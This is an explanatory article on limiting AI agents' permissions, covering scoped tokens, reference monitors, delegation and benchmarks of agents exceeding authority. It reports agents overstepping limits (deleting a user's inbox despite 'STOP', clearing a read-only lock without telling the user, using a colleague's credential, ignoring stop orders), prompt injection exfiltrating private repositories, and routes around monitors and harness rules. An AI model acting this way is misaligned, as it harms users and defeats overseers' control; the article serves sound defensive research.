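Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code in repositories. The assistant's classic access token has the `repo` scope, which opens about 40 tools, 16 of them able to write, and covers every repository the user can reach. The user asks the assistant to summarise the open issues in one repository, which takes two read-only tools. If the user can access 25 repositories, for example, and every tool works on all of them, the token allows about 1,000 combinations of tool and repository, while the task needs two.

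| Token (*C*) | Harness rules (*H*) | Pairs in *E* | Pairs that can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, `repo` scope | None | 40 × 25 = 1,000 | 16 × 25 = 400 |
| Classic, `repo` scope | Only the two tools | 2 × 25 = 50 | 0 |
| Read-only, one repository | None | 24 × 1 = 24 | 0 |
| Read-only, one repository | Only the two tools | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0 |

The user's own rights add no restriction here, because the user may write to all 25 repositories. If the user had read-only access to ten of them, *U* would remove 160 of the 400 write pairs from the first row.

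The surplus has already caused trouble. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of an instruction in a public repository that led an agent to read and publish its user's private repositories. A token with read access to only that public repository would have prevented this. The two-tool rule would have stopped the agent from publishing through GitHub, but not from reading private issues. The agent could then have leaked those issues if it had another way to send data out.

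People issue broad tokens because the next task may need more access than the current one. After the summary, the user may ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which involves writing code, and then to work in a different repository. Parkinson and colleagues cite a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed.

### Fitting the grant to the task

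One remedy is to set permissions separately for each task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that grants a permission only if it passes three checks. A fixed list limits the permissions each department may ever use. A classifier, here a small language model with 355 million parameters, predicts from the task description which permissions the task requires. A few rules block dangerous combinations, such as reading the database and emailing people outside the company, except in departments whose work calls for both.

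The dataset contained 600 tasks at a fictional company with six departments, each task labelled with the fewest of fifteen permissions it needed. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. The four riskiest permissions counted three points each, the next eight counted two and the last three counted one, so an agent that held all fifteen scored 31. The main measure was the share of those points that the system removed.

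Department ceilings alone removed 27.9%, the classifier alone removed 84.2%, and the two together removed 84.4%. The extra 0.2 points came from two tasks that lost a permission they needed, so they were not an improvement. The prohibitions added nothing, because no forbidden combination got past the classifier. When Noyan left the classifier out, the prohibitions cut three departments' ceilings by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

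The 84.4% figure overstates how well the system works because it counts every permission the system takes away, including those the task needed. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. With the classifier alone, 21% of tasks lost at least one necessary permission, and with the ceilings added, 23% did. Noyan had set a standard in advance for use in real companies, which required a precision of at least 0.90 and fewer than 10% of tasks losing a needed permission. No version met both conditions. When Noyan tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, as the classifier, only 11% of tasks lacked a permission they needed, but 42% received at least one they didn't need, compared with 23% for the small model.

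Noyan didn't run a live agent or stage any attacks, so the evaluation measures how much unneeded access the system removes, not how much harm this prevents. The classifier also relies on the task description, and if an attacker inserts text into that description, the classifier may grant more access than it should. Still, the gap between 27.9% and 84.2% is good evidence that job roles are a poor guide to what access a particular task requires.

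### What refusals cost

Self-enforcing permissions can block an agent from completing a task, a drawback the term tends to obscure, and some designs block more tasks than others. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, checks where data comes from as well as what a call does. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as using two language models, one that writes a plan from the user's request alone and another that reads untrusted material such as emails but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, tracks the origin of each piece of data and checks a policy before every tool call. If a planted sentence changes the recipient of a message, the interpreter can refuse to send it because the new address came from an untrusted source.

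Researchers disagree about whether this makes an agent less useful. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says that CaMeL's performance on tasks is comparable to that of an undefended agent, while Shi and colleagues say that it affects utility. Tests with more recent models support Shi and colleagues. In *AutoDojo* (2026), DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed 89.5% of AgentDojo's tasks with no defence and fewer than 60% with CaMeL. CaMeL also reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from roughly a fifth to under 3%. That trade-off might be acceptable to someone whose agent reads strangers' mail and can move money, but many users would probably switch the check off.

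Grossi and colleagues saw the same problem in human institutions. A postal service could prevent damaged deliveries by making every courier wait while the addressee opens the parcel, but hardly anyone would want this. They expect most institutions to make a few rules impossible to break and enforce the rest by detecting violations and responding to them.

### Why a missing credential binds, and where other routes remain

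Noyan's earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, which proposed the three-source system, argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential that isn't in its context, however it reasons and however good it is at evading detection. The argument works because Gmail decides whether to allow an operation by comparing it with the token. The model's intelligence, its motives and its explanation of why the deletion is necessary don't affect the decision. The model could try to guess a valid token, but Zhu and colleagues treat the chance of success as negligible.

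Penalties come after the act and depend on the agent's motives. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, observes that they work only to the extent that agents value what the institution controls. Parkinson and colleagues make a similar point about access budgets, which people conserve partly because they fear an audit. An agent has no such fear. Checks that read the agent's own words come before the act, but a more capable model may find wording that gets its request approved.

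The argument only covers the credential that is missing. An agent with a shell might find a different token in a configuration file, or a flaw in the service, and whether it can depends on the people who run and maintain those systems. With more than one route to a service, effective authority is the union of what each route allows:

*E* = (*C*₁ ∩ *H*₁ ∩ *U*) ∪ (*C*₂ ∩ *H*₂ ∩ *U*) ∪ …

Suppose the GitHub assistant has a classic token and the two-tool rule, which together leave 50 pairs, all of them reads. If the assistant also has a shell and can read the token from disk, it can reach GitHub through the shell, where the harness has no rule about GitHub. *E* then returns to everything the token covers, so the rule does not stop an agent that looks for a way around it. A read-only token for one repository would have limited access through both the tools and the shell.

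The same gap can exist between two tools in one harness. *Authority Is Not a String* applies its rules to a coding agent with four tools: `read`, `write`, `edit` and `bash`. Both `write` and `edit` change files, so denying only `write` doesn't protect any file. The design therefore gives both tools the same type of effect and attaches authority to the effect. The `bash` tool is harder to handle because a shell command can do nearly anything. It gets its own type, execution, and a wrapper recognises some commands, such as `grep` and `ls`, as only reading or navigation.

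A refusal message can lead an agent to a gap in the policy. When Progent blocks a call, it suggests that the agent try other tools or arguments, which helps an honest agent recover from a mistaken call. But if the policy blocks one way of deleting a file and overlooks another, the same suggestion encourages the agent to find the overlooked one.

Ghoroghi, who writes about agents that control heating and power in buildings, notes that blocking a command guarantees that the command doesn't run, but not that the room stays within its temperature limits, because the weather or another permitted command can still push it out. Likewise, a harness that denies `delete_message` guarantees only that this tool deletes nothing. The message can still be deleted if any other route to the mailbox allows it.

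## What these checks themselves depend on

A deny rule or a read-only token can stop an agent when its user isn't watching, but only if someone set it up correctly and the agent cannot bypass or change it. A sceptic might argue that such a check is itself a monitor, so permissions that rely on one still need monitoring.

### Whether a check counts as monitoring

A sceptic could reasonably call such a check external monitoring. It sits outside the model, inspects every call and refuses some, and security engineers call it a *reference monitor*. Some of these monitors also take account of what the agent did earlier. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines one that tracks the set *C* of tools the agent may currently use. When the agent reads something from an untrusted source, the monitor can withdraw a fixed set of tools *R*, leaving *C* \ *R*. For example, an assistant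 that can send email might lose that tool as soon as it opens a stranger's web page. This monitor does much of what a supervisor does, because it observes the agent's actions and responds to them.

The designer decided in advance that an agent loses those tools once it reads untrusted text, so the monitor withdraws them without checking whether the page contains an attack. Nobody has to watch the agent, and no system has to work out what it is trying to do.

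Other checks restrict the computer without observing the agent. *Permission Denied* (2026) tests coding agents on computers locked down in this way. At the strictest levels, most of the file system is read-only, network traffic goes through a proxy that the agent cannot reconfigure, and the agent runs under an account that cannot regain administrator rights. Nobody tells the agent about these limits, and it encounters them only as ordinary errors. A read-only disk blocks writes from every program, so it would be odd to call it a monitor of the agent.

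By contrast, many commercial harnesses use a second language model to review proposed commands before they run (*Tether*, 2026). This model judges each command as it comes, so it is external monitoring as well as a prior check. Fixed checks are not external monitoring, even when they record earlier actions.

*Kairos* (2026) points out that whether an action is authorised often depends on where its data came from, which a monitor can only approximate, and on the user's intent, which nobody can fully specify beforehand. A monitor that can only answer yes or no, without using judgement, must therefore refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through. The paper's proposed system, also called Kairos, holds an action's effects in a staging area and decides whether to allow them when they are about to become final. It must also tell the agent when it refuses an action, or the agent will carry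 on as if the action had succeeded.

### Three conditions from 1972

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but any of them might write a program that took over the operating system. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. It had to meet three conditions:

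- Every access passes through it.
- Nobody it checks can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Without the third condition, nobody could know whether the mechanism met the other two. Anderson thought hiring people to break in was a poor substitute, because if they found no flaw, the system's security would still be unknown.

The hardware of one Honeywell computer of the period confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write files, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that limit switched off, so some accesses escaped the check. Even if the operating system counted as part of the check, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely.

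Designers of agent security still use these conditions. *Causality Laundering* (2026) applies them to ARM, a program that sits between the model's client and the server that runs its tools. Every tool call passes through ARM because it is the only connection between the two. ARM runs in a separate process, so the agent cannot change its rules. People can test each of its four layers of rules separately. But ARM is the only connection only if somebody installs it that way. An agent that also has a shell with network access can use it to bypass ARM.

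Kairos checks data as it enters and leaves the agent's isolated environment, because inspecting tool calls reveals only the actions an agent declares. These checks cover every action as long as the isolation leaves no other way out. Isolation failed in some model evaluations in 2026. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes a reported case of an agent bypassing its environment's rules.

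On most operating systems, nearly every program that reads a file makes the same system call, so the kernel can check all those reads in one place. Many agents have no such single checkpoint. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to an untrusted user and the harness to the kernel, but finds no similarly narrow interface in the four agents it studies, which people run on their own computers and extend with add-ons called skills. One skill might read a file with `cat` and another with `grep`. A malicious skill might replace a trusted tool, so that the harness approves a familiar name and runs different code. Joshi's catalogue of harness decisions includes a similar gap, in which a sandbox restricts the commands that a harness launches but not the file tools inside the harness.

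The four agents were also poorly protected against tampering. In each, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. An operating system runs its checks at a higher privilege level than ordinary programs, so taking over one program doesn't give an attacker control of the checks.

The condition about size has become easier to meet for a monitor's core. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor whose core is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. Tether's policy engine also uses Lean, and its verified policy compiles directly into the program that does the checking. People still have to trust Agenra's compiler and the software it runs on.

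A language model that judges actions can't meet this condition, because nobody can analyse all its possible answers. It may also be open to tampering through the text it reads. Zabolotnii cites a test by METR, which evaluates AI models. A monitoring model scored actions out of ten, and a score of three or more paused the action for human review. A fake user message lowered the average score of a harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the score fell below three.

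### Where a harness keeps saved permissions

An agent that can edit the permission rules can get around the checks, even if the program that does the checking is protected. Many harnesses let a user answer a request with "always allow" and save that answer in a file. A coding agent, whose job is to edit files, could add its own approvals to that file if it has write access.

Joshi requires a harness to show the user what such a grant covers before saving it, and to save it only where the model cannot write in any mode. A file that only the user can change meets the storage requirement. A file in the project folder is easier to share, but a teammate or a stranger who sent the code could add permissions to it. Joshi therefore has the harness ignore permissions in a project's files until the user chooses to trust the folder.

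The rule can be broken by accident, for example if a sandboxed command can still write to the settings file in the user's home folder, or if an unattended scheduled task includes a command that adds a permission. Joshi tried to change the saved grants with the harness's file tools and from a sandboxed shell, and every attempt failed.

The same harness did less well overall. Of the 30 items on Joshi's checklist, it met 11, failed 14 and was not tested on 5. One of the failed items requires a harness to apply its prohibitions before it consults anything else. Joshi built the only harness assessed and was the sole assessor, so the results are weak evidence about other products. They suggest that a builder can know what a permission system should do and still fail to build one that does it.

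### Writing, narrowing and revoking a scope

Even a flawless monitor enforces only the policy it is given, so it cannot enforce a requirement that the policy omits. *Agenra* lists what the application around its monitor must get right, including what each tool does, which sources to trust and who may issue approvals. If an attacker changes an address in a trusted directory, the monitor will follow its rule correctly and let a message go to the attacker.

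Zabolotnii's experiments give some idea of how much a policy can miss. Zabolotnii tested a gate that let a coding agent change a file only if the change passed every check in a set. A model from another company, which had not seen the gate, wrote 124 new test cases, 79 of which contained a fault. The gate let 35 of the faulty changes through, including 16 of the 62 it was supposed to catch. An alternative that added up risk scores also let 35 through, even with its threshold tuned in hindsight. Neither could block a fault that none of the checks detected, so combining the checks better would not have helped.

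Writing a good policy takes detailed work for each kind of task. For the tests in *AGENTCAP* (2026), the designers wrote a policy for each domain from the descriptions of its tools and tasks. They specified which data to distrust, which arguments were sensitive and what information the agent had to gather before it changed anything. They then used the policies unchanged for both ordinary tasks and attacks. Because they had done this work beforehand, nobody had to intervene during the runs.

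Most users would rather describe an agent's permissions in a sentence than write a formal policy. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that such sentences are too imprecise to serve as the only limit, since "sensitive data" can mean different things in different settings. They suggest having a language model turn an instruction like "work on the project's folders but stay out of the financial ones" into formal rules, which the user reviews before they take effect. This works well for limits on resources, because a computer can list folders and accounts, but less well for limits on tasks, because "draft a financial report" doesn't correspond to any obvious list of operations.

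A permission that was appropriate in March may be too broad by June, if the project has ended and the agent can still access its files. An expiry date ends that access without anyone having to remember to revoke it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that permissions for high-stakes work last only as long as the task. It also proposes automatically cancelling an agent's tokens if its reputation score drops suddenly or software flags suspicious behaviour. That would be faster than waiting for a person to act, but it relies on external monitoring of the agent's conduct to determine when a permission should end.

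Anderson's conditions also omit much that the mechanism needs to work, such as reliable identification of users, physical security and protected communications. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* says more generally that a "collection of people, hardware, and software" has to carry out a security policy, and for an agent those people include whoever is responsible for cancelling the token.

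### Letting a model choose the permissions

Having a model decide which permissions each task needs can reduce this work. Noyan argues that companies settled for permissions based on job roles because nobody could reissue an employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and set the permissions immediately.

Models have not been very good at this. Yan and colleagues asked leading models to infer the permissions for a task, and the models left out some that the work required and granted others that were sensitive or that the work never used. Zabolotnii reports this as the main finding of their 2026 study, *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes the same pattern in AuthBench, a benchmark for this skill. It also cites a test in which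 ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, often used more privilege than a task required.

A model may request some permissions the task doesn't need and omit others that it does. Telling such a model to be more generous would lead it to grant even more unneeded access, while a stricter instruction would block more legitimate work. Yan and colleagues conclude that adjusting the models' level of caution would not solve the problem. Noyan's results, described earlier, fit this conclusion, since both the small classifier and the larger commercial model made both kinds of mistake.

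Noyan keeps the classifier separate from the agent, because a deceptive agent asked to state its own needs would invent reasons to get as many permissions as possible. Even if planted text fools the classifier, a fixed list for each department can limit the damage, because the classifier can grant only permissions on that list and no forbidden combinations of them. People have to write the list, but only once per department instead of once per task.

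### Passing a permission to another agent

Agents increasingly hand parts of their work to other agents. If a sub-agent received everything its parent could do, one bad document in a minor subtask could put the whole grant at risk. Tomašev and colleagues want the parent to pass on only the part of its authority that the subtask requires. If *P*₀ is what the user granted to the first agent, *P*₁ what that agent passed on, and so on, then

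*P*₀ ⊇ *P*₁ ⊇ *P*₂ ⊇ …

and no agent in the chain can do anything that the user's original grant did not cover. An agent that manages a shop's records might let a sub-agent read last month's orders without letting it read other months or change anything.

Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent may be competent to use a permission without being competent to choose who else should have it. They suggest separately limiting which permissions an agent may pass on, and having an outside party approve doubtful transfers. They also say that cancelling a permission should cancel every token further down the delegation chain, so that a sub-agent can't keep using authority its parent has lost.

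The service at the end of the chain needs a way to verify who granted a permission, to which agent and within what limits. South and colleagues propose doing this with an extension of OAuth, the standard behind Gmail's tokens, that uses three linked tokens. The first identifies the user, and the second identifies the agent and can describe what it is. The third, the delegation token, states what the agent may do for that user and when the permission expires, and can specify where the service can check whether anyone has revoked it. This token refers to the other two, and the user signs it cryptographically, so the signature no longer matches if the agent edits the limits.

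A parent agent could pass a narrower permission to a sub-agent by signing a new token that refers to its own. The service would have to verify every signature back to the user and check that no token allowed more than the one before it. The signatures would prove what each party granted, but not that the user understood the list of permissions or that the parent chose a sensible subset of them.

### Harmless permissions that combine

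Narrowing limits what the agents in one chain can do together as well as separately. If a parent gives *P*₁ to one sub-agent and *P*₂ to another, both sets lie within the parent's grant *P*, so *P*₁ ∪ *P*₂ does too. But if two agents with separate grants *P* and *Q* can influence each other, they may together be able to do anything in *P* ∪ *Q*, a combination that perhaps nobody approved.

Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that checking permissions one at a time misses what an agent can bring about through others. An agent that cannot open a confidential file may be authorized to approve someone else's access to it. Or an agent may write to a folder that a more powerful agent takes its input from.

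Parisel's method looks for such connections before anyone deploys the agents. It arranges a company's resources in a tree, with the company at depth 0, departments at depth 1 and smaller units below. The distance between two actions is

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and *F* runs from 1 to 2 according to how sensitive they are. The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second can read, and if the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read reaches a threshold that the company chooses.

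Suppose a support agent writes summaries of customers' messages in a shared folder. A payroll agent reads that folder and also reads salary records in another department. The smallest unit that contains both the folder and the records is the whole company, so *D* = 0. If the records have a sensitivity of 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × ½ = 0.875. If the payroll agent instead read only ordinary files in the support department, *D* would be 1 and the distance would be 1 × ⅛ = 0.125. With a threshold of 0.5, the method would draw an arrow only in the first case, where text planted in a customer's message might reach an agent that can read salary records.

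Agents that can message each other count as connected in both directions, because both requests and replies can carry instructions. Parisel states that an arrow shows a possible route, whether or not anything has travelled along it. The method may therefore flag many harmless pairs, and people have to choose the threshold and decide what to do about the results.

Some systems already forbid dangerous combinations of permissions. AGENTCAP's policies, for example, can prevent an agent from holding two hazardous permissions at once. But if a system applies such a rule to each agent separately, two agents can each hold one of the permissions and pass data through a shared folder without breaking the rule.

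## How far agents keep to permissions that nothing enforces

Many agents have a broad credential and an instruction about what not to do with it. If no token, harness rule or file permission blocks a forbidden act, the limit holds only while the model follows the instruction. In 2026, several groups measured how well models follow such instructions, and their results vary widely with the model, the wording of the instruction and what goes wrong during the task.

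### How a sentence guides a model

A model writes its reply piece by piece, basing each piece on all the text in its *context*, which is everything the harness has sent it. "Delete nothing" is part of that text and makes a deletion call less likely, but an error message or an urgent request elsewhere in the context may make one more likely. Developers train models to give the user's instructions more weight than text the agent comes across while working, but nothing in the software guarantees that they will.

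Celebi gives an example of how little it can take to outweigh an instruction. An agent is allowed to read only the files in one user's folder. It then receives a message that the user said it was fine to read system files for a diagnostic, with a request to check the computer's list of accounts. The message only gives a second account of what the user wants, without telling the model to ignore its instructions or claiming any special authority. A model that had the limit only in its instructions made the tool call.

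Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested a notice that servers could show to agents at login, stating that automated access was prohibited and that AI agents should disconnect and tell their operator. An agent had to log in to a server and report how much disk space was free. Its credentials worked, and nothing blocked it if it ignored the notice.

In a small first test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always withdrew when they saw the notice and always finished the task when they didn't. When the agent's instructions added that the owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o went ahead in four runs out of five, while GPT-4o-mini still withdrew. GPT-4o was arguably right, since an owner may overrule a general notice. In a larger test, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always withdrew, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash withdrew in 55% to 75% of runs, and Llama 3.3 mostly failed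 to engage with the notice. These models were old by late 2026, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

A request to stop partway through a task worked less well. Munirathinam had agents run a health check on a server and, after the first or second command, told them to stop. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 runs, and ran about two and a half more commands on average. They never mentioned the order when it appeared in a command's output, and when it appeared as a message in the conversation, they mentioned it every time but still finished the check. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs on the same set-up. A harness that ended the agent's loop when it detected the order stopped all 120 runs across six models, compared with 23% when the models had to stop themselves.

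Notices in tool output also have a problem that better models may not fix. A genuine notice from a server's owner looks much like an instruction planted by an attacker. A model that has learned to ignore commands in tool output will resist more attacks, but it will probably also ignore more genuine notices.

### When the instruction disappears

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave an agent almost the same task as the inbox user did in the earlier example. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a harness that people install on their own computers. In a post quoted on Simon Willison's blog, Yue says she asked the agent to suggest messages to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to".

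This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and triggered *compaction*, in which the harness replaces a long conversation with a summary so that the model has room to continue. According to Yue, the agent lost the instruction during compaction and started deleting.

A screenshot on Willison's blog shows Yue telling the agent "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and "STOP OPENCLAW" two minutes later. The agent carried on, and one comment in its code read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes her as saying she had to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". She killed the processes there.

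Accounts differ on how much the agents deleted. Goldman reported that they deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that they deleted hundreds of emails. The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* refers only to an attempt to delete emails.

It is also unclear how far compaction caused the agent's behaviour. Yue had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find from the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the instructions to stop, because those were new. Windows Central reported that the agent afterwards apologised and wrote the need for approval into its memory as a "hard rule". But that rule is still text, which a model can misjudge or a later summary can omit. A read-only token would have protected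 the messages whatever happened to the context.

Researchers have since found that compaction often loses this kind of instruction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that when agents began with three rules, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions of the form "don't touch X" far more often than descriptions of what to build. For models with very long contexts, task scores barely changed, so a developer who checks only whether the agent finishes its work could miss that its limits are gone.

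Saving the full conversation to a file before compaction didn't consistently help. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), which uses an example close to Yue's, proposes extracting such limits from the conversation and storing them separately from the summary. This should help preserve them, but the model still has to follow them.

An instruction can also lose influence while it is still in the context. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this effect, in which models give less attention to a single sentence as a conversation grows, from deletion by a summary. It also describes an attack in which someone steers the summary into omitting a legitimate limit. The attacker adds no forbidden command for a filter to catch, because the attack works by removing the user's words.

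### Choosing among the tools on offer

A model plans with the tools the harness shows it, so the list of tools influences what the agent does. If the list has no deletion tool, the model will usually plan without one. When several tools could do a job, the model chooses between them by their names and descriptions, which seldom make clear how much authority each tool uses. Parkinson and colleagues argued that a planner can't reliably prefer the least powerful option without this information.

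In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents use more authority than they need. Each of their 544 scenarios gave the agent six tools, any of which could complete the task. In one scenario, the agent had to change an employee's manager. Three tools did this through the normal personnel system, with its checks and audit log. The other three had far more authority. One of them, for example, wrote directly to the employee database. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call would have worked.

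The measure was how often an agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10%. Agents did this more often after ordinary tools failed. In 5 scenarios GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool, in 13 it switched after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 it switched after trying two.

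No agent broke a rule in these tests, because every tool on the list was allowed. But the results suggest that when something goes wrong, many models will use whatever authority they have, including permissions the task doesn't need.

A natural remedy is to tell the model how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models with a label on each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". In other runs they added an instruction to use the least privilege necessary and to retry at the same level after a failure. Nothing enforced either one. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, one of the larger models:

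| What the model received | Powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels alone halved the benchmark's main measure but mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. The model would try each ordinary tool once, get three errors and then use a powerful one, even though retrying any ordinary tool would have worked. The instruction, which advised retrying, had a larger effect. Labels in the same format that gave only a tool's response time did not reduce the problem on any model, so the content of the labels mattered.

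Some models also completed fewer tasks because of their restraint. Without labels or the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned to a powerful tool too early in only 1.5% of scenarios, but it completed 19.9% of them. It typically tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. With the instruction, it completed 32.0%, partly because it retried more often.

### A benchmark that leaves the forbidden act possible

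The most direct evidence comes from AuthorizationBench, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, published in October. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its principal had authorised, from sources such as online forums, news reports and research papers. They wrote each case as a contract

*A* = (*I*, *C*, *O*)

where *I* is the principal's instruction, *C* is the set of criteria for completing the task, and *O* is the set of acts outside the authorisation. In one case, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also posts sensitive code to the forum from the user's account. It has met a criterion in *C* and committed an act in *O*.

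Zhang and colleagues expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. They designed every task so that the forbidden acts were technically possible but unnecessary. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and refused permission for anything on the forbidden list, but never contacted the agent first. They tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. Each of these 24 configurations attempted every task once, for 6,864 runs in all. Another model judged whether each run contained a forbidden act, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 97 of 100 runs.

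Agents committed at least one forbidden act in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate also varied by harness, from about 14% in two of them to 18.9% in the third.

Agents did something forbidden in 19.1% of the runs they completed, so completing a task does not show that an agent kept to its permissions. In other runs, agents did something forbidden and still failed the task. Gemini 3.8 Flash was asked to find a sales target in its workspace, but it searched the home directory outside the workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps before finishing.

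Zhang and colleagues also compared the rates under different conditions:

| Condition | Runs with a forbidden act | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% | 0.77 |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% | |
| Act causes direct harm | 17.9% | 0.12 |
| Act causes no direct harm | 20.8% | |
| Malicious injection | 17.6% | 0.002 |
| Benign pressure | 23.5% | |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing | 14.0% | <0.001 |
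| Agent did not | 21.6% | |

Reasoning effort had no overall effect, which is evidence against the idea that agents overstep their permissions because they think too little and would stop if given more time to think.

Agents committed more breaches under ordinary pressure than under attack. In the benign cases, the permitted route might take more steps than a shortcut, or an expired instruction might still look current. In the attacks, a document might contain a command to do the forbidden act or a forged approval for it. Developers have worked hard to train models to resist planted commands, which may explain part of the gap. The gap also means that an agent can pass every test of resistance to attack and still do things its user never authorised when no attacker is involved.

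Agents that consulted the user overstepped less often, even after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and domain. This doesn't show that asking caused the difference, because a cautious agent may both ask more and overstep less. The simulated user also answered promptly and never approved a forbidden act, whereas a real user may be asleep or may approve a request without reading it. Agents asked before finishing in only 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often, in 45.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%.

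The 19.2% rate comes from tasks that Zhang and colleagues built from known failures. Most everyday tasks probably give an agent less reason to overstep, so 19.2% isn't an everyday rate, although they write that someone who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep on one. The benchmark could also miss some breaches, because it counted only the acts listed for each task and stopped runs after about five minutes or 35 turns. An agent that works overnight has more chances to overstep and to lose its instructions.

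For tasks like these, small numbers add up quickly. If breaches are independent, the chance of at least one in ten tasks is

1 − (1 − 0.192)¹⁰ ≈ 0.88

or about 88%. The best configuration's rate gives 67% and the worst gives 95%. But independence is a strong assumption. In Celebi's experiments, 95% of the combinations of scenario, model and condition produced the same result in every repeated trial. If AuthorizationBench behaved similarly, an agent that did one task ten times would have a chance of a breach much closer to 19%. The 88% fits ten different tasks better.

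### A locked file and a written rule

Models sometimes realise they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tried to avoid this by starting from 100 recorded sessions of real work between programmers and a coding agent. They cut each session partway through and continued it with the model under test as the agent, while another model played the user and supplied the results of tool calls. A judge found the continued sessions about as realistic as the originals. In 900 audits published in November 2026, no model stated outright that it was being tested, though five showed some suspicion.

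Each audit steered the session towards one of three situations. In the first, the user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow. The three models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, edited files anyway in 6 to 31 sessions out of 100. In the second, the agent's own credential failed, but a colleague's was in a nearby file. The models used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 sessions, but they didn't always find it, so their tendency to use it may be higher than these counts indicate.

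In the third situation, the agent needed to edit a file that the system had marked read-only. The models bypassed the lock in 87 to 94 sessions out of 100. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, first tried to restore its own write permission. When that failed, it found a second flag that made the file unchangeable, recognised why the flag was blocking it, and cleared it. It never told the user, and it described each step as if it were a routine repair.

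This lock was a weak prior check because the agent could remove it. It was also ambiguous, since a file may be read-only on purpose or by mistake. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the 100 sessions with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the lock entirely, but Kimi K3 still bypassed it in 13 sessions. In one of them, it called the rule a "hard constraint" in its reasoning and then wrote, "I need to work around it."

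A written rule stopped two of the three models where a removable lock had not. The models could tell from the lock only that a write had failed, not that somebody wanted it to fail, which the rule made clear. A clear written limit can be worth adding even where a technical one exists, particularly if the agent has enough access to undo the technical one.

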